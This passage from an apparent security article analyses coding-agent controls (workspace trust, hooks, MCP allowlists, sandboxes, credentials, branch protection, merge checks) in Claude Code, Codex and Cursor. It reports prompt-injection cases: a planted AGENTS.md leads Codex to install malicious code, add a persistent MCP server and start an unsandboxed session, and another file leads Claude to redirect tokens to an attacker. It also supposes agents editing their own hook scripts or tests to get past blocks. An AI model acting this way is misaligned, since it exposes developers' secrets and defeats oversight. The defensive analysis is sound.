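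Older products had made the same mistake with `git status`. Nizry cites flaws in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains development tools, with identifiers from 2021 and 2022, so anyone building a new harness could have known about the problem. A sound test is to log every program run and every network request made before consent, as Nizry did.

### Codex and approvals that outlive the content

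Check Point Research found a related flaw in Codex's command-line program, which started MCP servers from a repository's configuration without asking the user. Codex trusted any entry in that configuration, regardless of what it contained. Somebody could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for it to pass review, and then replace it with a malicious one. As with a plugin that changes after a company has approved it, the approval was not tied to the code that later ran.

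As of May 2026, Codex handles hooks more strictly than before. When a user approves a hook, Codex records a hash of its definition so that it can detect later changes, which need a new review. Installing a plugin does not approve its hooks, so they go through the same review.

OpenAI's wording suggests that the hash covers only the hook's definition. Several of OpenAI's examples run a script stored in the repository. If the hash doesn't cover that script, a later commit could change it without changing the hash. A reviewer who approves such a hook would in effect be approving any future version of the script. Keeping the script outside the repository, in a folder that only an administrator can change, avoids this.

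### An instruction file that had the agent change its settings

An attacker does not need to supply a settings file if a plain instruction file can get the agent to write one. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, begins with a case in which the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The agent had been following an `AGENTS.md` file, Codex's equivalent of `CLAUDE.md`, in the Downloads folder.

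Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever's researchers showed that a website can save such a file there without a click, but they did not show that this attacker did so. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first. The attack also requires someone to start an agent in that folder.

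*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes the planted file as 13 kilobytes of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines. The length helped, because Codex refused a short request to install a package. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The figure is therefore good evidence that Codex followed the file, but weaker evidence of how often it would install the real package.

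David explains that before the installation, Codex added an MCP server called "project tools" to its own configuration file, which applies to every project on the machine. Codex starts the servers in that file when it launches, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions. Deleting `AGENTS.md` would not remove the server. `AGENTS.md` also contained instructions for Codex to start a second session without approval prompts or a sandbox.

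The researchers then wrote their own file for Claude Code, with instructions to make a small settings change presented as the address of a company gateway. The change would send Claude's requests, including the developer's login token, to an attacker's server. Claude made the change in about 50% of tests, although Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such changes. The effect resembles Check Point's API flaw, but the December 2025 fix does not help because the developer has already trusted the folder.

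Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agents follow instruction files by design. That is fair for reading the files, but it doesn't mean an agent must be able to add a permanent server to its own settings. A vendor could require confirmation for that change, wherever the request came from.

The report's figures on exposure are less useful. Forever writes in one place that about half of its customers run an agent in their Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees who used these agents at all. David could not check the company's numbers independently, and Forever sells software that blocks such attacks.

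NVIDIA's security testers found that a malicious dependency could add `AGENTS.md` instructions that Codex then followed. An attacker who controls a dependency can already run some code on the machine, but the instructions also let them influence what the agent writes.

### Which controls would have stopped the Codex attack

Hooks and allowlists would have helped at some points in this attack and not at others.

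| Control | Effect on the attack |
| :- | :- |
| Workspace trust | None if the developer had used Codex in Downloads before, since Codex then trusts the folder |
| Managed hooks only | None, because the attack did not add a hook |
| A hook that refuses changes to Codex's configuration | Blocks the edit if Codex makes it with a tool that hooks cover |
| A hook that checks installation commands | Misses the installation if the new MCP server starts it, because there is no tool call to check |
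| An approved server list in `requirements.toml` | Disables the new server unless both its name and its command or URL match an approved entry |

The server list is the most dependable of these because Codex checks a server just before starting it, regardless of which tool wrote the entry or how the instructions were worded. The list would not stop the agent from installing the package directly, though Codex had refused the short request to do so.

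An administrator can set Claude Code's API address in managed settings, which override the developer's. It is safer to deliver these settings through a device policy than through Anthropic's console, because Claude Code does not download the console's settings if the developer's shell specifies another API address. A redirect to another address could therefore disable the policy meant to prevent it.

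David's simpler advice is not to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder that you don't control. A developer who wants an agent to sort downloaded files can check them for instruction files and move them into a new folder before starting the agent.

### Keeping the agent out of its own settings

The Downloads attack needed a hostile file, but an agent could also weaken its restrictions by mistake. Anthropic's example hook `block-rm.sh` is stored in the project's `.claude/hooks` folder, where the developer's account can change it. Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up a build, and the hook blocks the deletion. The agent might decide that the script is faulty and edit it. The settings file would still list the hook, and the hook would still run, but it would no longer block anything.

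Claude Code has some protection against this. According to an unofficial reference hosted by Mintlify, it prompts the developer before any change to `.claude/`, `.git/` or the configuration folders of common editors, even in modes that skip other prompts. This gives the developer a chance to notice an edit to the settings or the hook script. But the harness has to detect the edit before it can prompt, and it may miss one made by a script inside an approved command.

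File permissions are more reliable because they do not depend on recognising a command. Claude Code reads managed settings from system folders, which a company can protect from ordinary accounts, except in the Linux subsystem on Windows. An agent running under an ordinary account then cannot change the settings. The scripts that the hooks call, and any files those scripts read, need the same protection. The protection fails if the developer works from an administrator account and the agent inherits its rights.

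For project settings that developers need to edit, a `ConfigChange` hook can reject changes during a session. It has to be a managed hook, because otherwise the agent could remove it first. The hook monitors configuration, so a company should not expect it to detect changes to a script that the configuration refers to.

### What workspace trust holds back

Since the fixes, Claude Code has not applied a repository's hooks, MCP servers, API address or allow rules until the developer trusts the workspace. In an untrusted project, Codex ignores the project's own hooks but still loads those from the user and the system, so refusing trust does not switch off the company's policy.

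This protects a developer who opens an unfamiliar folder and says no, but it does much less for one who says yes, because a single answer covers everything in the folder, including files the developer has not read. A more detailed warning can show that the repository contains hooks, but the developer still has to open the scripts to learn what they do.

Developers have understandable reasons to accept anyway. The dialog appears before they can use the agent in the folder, so if they refuse, they have to do the work some other way. The original wording about permission also suggested that they would have another chance to object, which is how Donenfeld and Vanunu first read it. Accepting is also nearly always harmless. If a developer opens 200 folders in a year and one is hostile, accepting is the right choice for the other 199, and the prompt for the hostile folder looks much the same as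 the rest.

The trust decision also applies to a folder more than to its contents. According to Mintlify's reference, Claude Code stores the decision for later sessions. A developer might trust a repository in March and pull a commit with a new hook in June, with the March decision still in place. The Downloads folder is the clearest example, since its contents change every time someone saves a file there. Codex's review of individual hooks handles such changes better because it detects new and changed definitions, but it also prompts developers more often, so they may fall into the same habit of accepting.

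Companies can limit the harm from trusting a hostile repository by allowing only managed hooks and servers on an approved list. The repository's own hooks and any unlisted servers then won't start, but its instruction files can still influence the model.

### Sessions with nobody to ask

Claude Code's `-p` option runs a single prompt and exits. Scripts and automated build jobs use it when no one is present to answer a dialog. Mintlify's *CLI flags* explains that Claude Code skips the trust dialog in this mode and warns users to run it only in folders they trust.

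In March 2026, i9wa4 reported in *Claude Workspace Trust Fix* that version 2.1.69 also skipped the underlying trust check, so hooks ran without anyone accepting the folder. The report also describes the opposite fault in interactive sessions, where Claude Code silently skipped the developer's own hooks because it had not recorded that the developer accepted the folder. Neither account comes from Anthropic, but the two agree. A company should assume that a `-p` session runs a repository's hooks without asking, and test this with a harmless hook on the version it uses.

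Jobs that review pull requests from strangers are the most exposed. A pull request can include a settings file with a hook, and if the job starts Claude Code in the pull request's copy of the code, the hook runs with the job's access rights, which may include credentials for publishing software. The model's judgement offers no protection, because the harness can start the hook before the model has read anything.

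An administrator can stop a repository's hooks from running on a build machine by setting `allowManagedHooksOnly` in a managed settings file on that machine. The file is needed because settings sent from Anthropic's servers may not reach the build job. The MCP allowlist has to be locked separately, since blocking hooks does not block MCP servers.

Codex has the safer default for hooks, skipping any that nobody has reviewed. To run unreviewed hooks, a job has to pass an option whose name begins with `--dangerously`, which OpenAI intends for automation that has already checked its hooks elsewhere. But Codex also skips a project's own policy hook in a job where nobody has approved it, so a hook that the job depends on should come from `requirements.toml`.

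## Which guarantees have to come from outside the agent

Locked settings apply only to the harness that reads them. A developer can still open an ordinary terminal and run `git push`, and a script the agent starts can do the same without making a tool call that a hook could check. If a rule must hold in those cases too, something outside the harness must enforce it, such as the operating system, a limited credential or the server that receives the request.

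How much enforcement a company needs outside the agent depends on what it wants to forbid. A rule that secrets must not leave the machine is much harder to enforce than a ban on pushing to the main branch, because it covers every route by which data can travel rather than one operation on one server.

### Keeping an agent off the main branch

The table compares five ways to enforce the rule against pushing to main.

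| Layer | What it checks | Who can switch it off | What remains possible |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Instruction in `CLAUDE.md` | Nothing. The model only reads it | Anyone who can edit the file | Any push, if the model disregards the instruction |
| Hook on the shell tool | The text of each command that the model requests | An administrator, and also the developer unless the hook is in managed settings | A push from a script, an MCP server or an ordinary terminal |
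| Tool allowlist | Which servers and tools the agent may use | Whoever controls the list | A push through any tool still on the list, including the shell |
| Credential without write access | The account's rights, which the code host checks on each request | Whoever issues credentials | A push with another credential on the machine |
| Branch protection | Every push to main that reaches the code host | The repository's administrators | A push from an exempt account, or a bad change that passes review |

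Write access on a code host usually covers a whole repository, so a credential that lets the agent push a feature branch also lets it push to main, unless a branch rule prevents it. A company can instead give the agent write access only to a fork, a separate copy of the repository, and have it propose changes through pull requests. The company must then keep the developer's own key out of the agent's reach, or the agent can use it to push to the original repository.

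In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic automatically keeps the user's GitHub token outside the session's virtual machine and issues more limited credentials for use inside it.

Branch protection is the most dependable layer for this policy because it applies to scripts and ordinary terminals as well as to tool calls. Exemptions are its weak point. In the attack Pillar Security described, a stolen token was enough to bypass the main branch's protection. An agent is therefore safer using its own account, with no exemptions, than using a senior developer's account.

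A network limit cannot replace branch protection, since a push to main and a push to a feature branch go to the same host. It can also lead a team to loosen its controls. For example, Git connections over SSH fail inside Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. Anthropic recommends switching to HTTPS or, failing that, running Git's network commands outside the sandbox, where they can reach any host.

### What the sandboxes cover

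Preventing secrets from leaving the machine requires limits on file and network access, which a sandbox usually provides. Of the controls on the developer's machine, a sandbox comes closest to Anderson's reference monitor, because the operating system checks each access as it happens. The limits also apply to programs that a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* (copy of June 2026) lists Git, package managers and test runners as examples.

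However, the harness runs more than shell commands, and the built-in sandboxes leave much of the rest outside.

| | Claude Code (documentation up to version 2.1.285) | Codex (June and July 2026) | Cursor (October 2026) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Default | Off | On | On for shell commands that can run in it, in the recommended mode |
| Local MCP servers | Outside, with the user's full access | Under their own controls | Outside the shell sandbox. An allowlist or a classifier decides on calls |
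| Command hooks | Outside, with the user's full access | Not specified | Not specified |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Each new domain needs approval | Off | Open to a list of common development sites |

The entries for Codex come from OpenAI's *Permissions* and *Agent approvals & security*, and those for Cursor come from Cursor's *Run Modes*. None of the three specifies where hooks run. A team can find out by having a harmless hook create a file outside the project folder. If the file appears, the sandbox's write limits do not apply to the hook.

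Cursor's classifier is a small model that reviews calls the sandbox does not contain, including MCP calls. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked.

Claude Code runs hooks with full access, so a sandboxed command that could edit a hook could escape its limits the next time the hook ran. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's settings files, the `.claude/hooks` folder and the project's MCP configuration. The block also applies to scripts run by an approved command, whose writes a permission prompt may miss. But a hook script stored elsewhere in the project, such as in a `scripts` folder, isn't on Anthropic's list of protected paths, so file permissions have to protect it.

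A sandbox can also fail open. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for instance because a Linux package is missing, commands run without it by default. Commands always run unsandboxed on Windows outside the Linux subsystem. The model can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, without a prompt if a permission rule allows the command. Administrators can prevent both by setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. Codex on macOS does not run a command if the sandbox cannot enforce the selected policy.

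As with hooks, it matters who can write the settings that define a sandbox. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, a repository's file takes priority over the user's, and Cursor combines their lists of writable paths, so a repository can let commands write to more places. It can also add network destinations, unless a team administrator has set a list of them. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores repository settings that loosen the sandbox if an administrator has stopped it from rerunning commands outside the sandbox. Developers can still exempt commands in their own settings.

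A company can put hooks, MCP servers and file tools behind one boundary by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. Claude Code doesn't check whether it is running in a container, so a company that requires one has to use device management to stop developers from running the agent elsewhere.

### Keeping secrets on the machine

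Suppose a project keeps an API key in its `.env` file. These are the main ways to stop an agent from sending it out.

| Layer | What it checks | Who can switch it off | What remains possible |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hook that scans for keys | Whether a call's arguments contain text that looks like a key | An administrator, and also the developer unless the hook is in managed settings | Sending the key in an altered form, or from a script |
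| Server allowlist | The identity of each MCP server | Whoever controls the list | Sending the key to an approved server or through the shell |
| File and network sandbox | Files and connections that sandboxed commands try to open | An administrator, and also the developer unless the settings are locked | A leak through an allowed site or a tool outside the sandbox |
| No secret on the machine | Nothing, because there is no secret to find | Whoever issues credentials | Misuse of whatever access the agent still has |

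Taken literally, the policy fails as soon as the agent reads the file, even without an attack, because the harness sends what the model reads to the model's provider. Anthropic points out that a sandbox does not change this. A company should decide whether its rule exempts the provider. If it doesn't, the agent must never read the secret.

In Claude Code, the sandbox's `denyRead` setting stops shell commands from reading a file but doesn't restrict the `Read` tool. A permission rule that denies reading the file covers both, because Claude Code also applies such rules to the sandbox. Without either, a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block.

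Cursor's defaults are also broad. Sandboxed commands can read `~/.ssh`, where developers keep login keys, and connect to sites such as GitHub, where outsiders also have accounts. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a stricter read mode that hides everything in `~/.ssh` except the list of known servers. Teams can also limit connections to their own list of sites.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out any key it can read, and without file limits it could gain network access by changing something outside the sandbox.

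Even with both, secrets can leak through an allowed site. Claude Code's proxy, which relays the sandbox's network traffic, normally checks only the host name that a program supplies and does not inspect encrypted connections, so it cannot distinguish a package download from an upload of secrets to the same host. Anthropic also warns that some programs may be able to disguise the real destination. Companies that need stricter checks can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

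Claude Code can also let a command use a secret without having access to its value, which Anthropic calls masking. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved hosts. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. On macOS, commands cannot read a masked file at all. By default, if Claude Code finds nothing to mask in a file, commands can read the original, so blocking the file is safer when a pattern might miss the key. Masking also does not limit what the agent does with the key, so if the key permits deleting a database, a command can still send that request.

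The most reliable protection is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach. In Codex's cloud environments, OpenAI makes configured secrets available while a project's dependencies are installed, then removes them before the agent starts. Some credentials have to stay within reach, and the protection is then to limit what they can be used for. For agents that run in a company's own environment, OpenAI warns that generated code can read the environment's key. That key can only connect environments, and OpenAI tells developers to store the more powerful application key elsewhere.

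Source code is an exception, because the agent cannot work on files it cannot read. To keep the code secret, the company has to rely on network limits and its agreement with the model's provider.

### What a hook adds to a sandbox

A sandbox allows everything within its boundary. A coding agent needs to write to the project folder, so the sandbox also lets it delete a developer's uncommitted work there. A hook receives the call's arguments, so it can refuse that deletion and still let the agent remove a build folder. It can also distinguish a test ticket from a customer's, which a network limit can't do because it applies to the whole host that stores both.

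Hooks can also explain a refusal. A command that breaks the sandbox's file limits may return only "Operation not permitted", which leaves unclear whether the cause is a fault or a policy. The agent may then request to run the command outside the sandbox. A hook can instead return a message telling the agent to push a feature branch and open a pull request. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with outdated dependencies, agents usually corrected their mistake after such a message.

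The hook's record is also more useful to an investigator than a list of blocked connections, because it can include session and call identifiers for matching a refused push with the conversation that led to it.

### What a hook's log can establish

A log entry is evidence that the harness passed a particular call to the hook, and it can include the hook's response. An entry from a `PreToolUse` hook shows only that the call was requested, since another hook may have denied it or the command may have failed. An entry from `PostToolUse`, which runs after the tool, is better evidence that the command ran.

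A missing log entry is weak evidence that a call didn't happen, because the hook may not have run on it. The log also omits actions taken by a script, so it may list `npm test` but not the files the tests changed.

The log's location also matters. In Anthropic's examples, hooks record shell commands in `~/.claude/bash.log` and configuration changes in `~/claude-config-audit.log`. Both files are in the developer's home folder, where the developer can edit or delete them, and so can the agent if it runs a command outside the sandbox.

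Sending each log entry to a central server protects the entries that arrive. Codex can export its record of approvals and tool results this way, but OpenAI's documentation said in June 2026 that the export is off by default. Codex sends these events in batches, and any remaining ones when it shuts down, so a crash could presumably lose the last few.

### What a check at merge or deployment adds

Even a complete log would not show whether the agent's work should go into the product. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) treats logs, hook results and test reports as candidate evidence, and proposes rules for deciding when such evidence justifies a merge, a deployment or another step with real consequences.

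Suppose a hook runs the tests and they pass, but the agent then edits another file and opens a pull request. The log is accurate, but it describes an earlier version of the code. Koch's rules use digests (checksums) to tie each piece of evidence to an exact commit and to the version of the policy in force. The system compares the digests again immediately before the merge. It also checks that any approval is still valid, covers this action and has not already been used for another.

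The rules also limit what each source can establish. Somebody other than the agent lists the properties that a source is able to show. For a piece of evidence *e*, the system accepts only the claimed properties that are also on the source's list:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

A merge can go ahead only if the properties accepted from all the passing evidence together cover everything it requires, and no evidence for the same claim reports a failure. Suppose a merge requires passing tests and a person's approval. A hook's record claims both, but the list of properties accepted from that hook includes only the tests. The approval is still missing, so the merge cannot go ahead. In Koch's strict version, the system rejects the whole record because it claims a property that isn't on the list.

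Koch also freezes the requirements before the checks begin. Otherwise an agent whose change fails a test could edit the test. Many projects keep their tests and test settings in the same repository as the code, so a person should review changes to those files. Koch does not count a second model as an independent authority just because it has a different prompt.

So far, this is a proposal. Koch's software applies the rules to prepared cases, but he has not tested it with live products such as Claude Code or Codex, or shown that it reduces defects. He also excludes cases where an authorised person approves something dishonestly.

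Teams can adopt the main idea without Koch's framework. A code host can have the tests run on the exact commit in the pull request, on a machine the agent does not control, and refuse the merge if they fail. Because this check examines the final files, it covers edits that no hook recorded. At deployment, an admission controller can make a similar check. Koch's example is Gatekeeper, which checks each change to a server cluster against a policy and can deny it.

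These checks come too late to prevent some harm. If the agent pushes a feature branch that contains a key, the key has left the machine even if the code host later refuses the merge. A merge check also has nothing to examine if the agent deletes a database and commits no code.

### The cost in time and prompts

Developers may fairly object that some layers slow them down and add prompts. Branch protection and limited credentials, however, do not prompt anyone during a session, and their main drawback is the review before a merge, which many teams already require.

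A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts. In one of Claude Code's two sandbox modes, most sandboxed commands run without approval, because the sandbox's limits apply whatever the command does. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox reduces approval fatigue because developers no longer have to confirm every low-risk command.

The objection is more convincing for tools that do not work inside a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients cannot connect from inside it, even to an approved host. A team can exempt these tools, but then either the prompts return or a permission rule lets the tools run with the developer's full access. If much of a team's work needs these exemptions, running the whole agent in a virtual machine may be less trouble.

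Narrow exemptions from the sandbox reduce safety less than broad ones. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. One of its sample rules covers the commands that view and list pull requests, but not the one that merges them.

A team can also drop confirmation prompts that repeat a limit enforced elsewhere. If the code host already protects main, asking the developer to confirm that a push goes to another branch adds little to that protection. Prompts are more useful before actions that nothing outside the agent would prevent or reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work.
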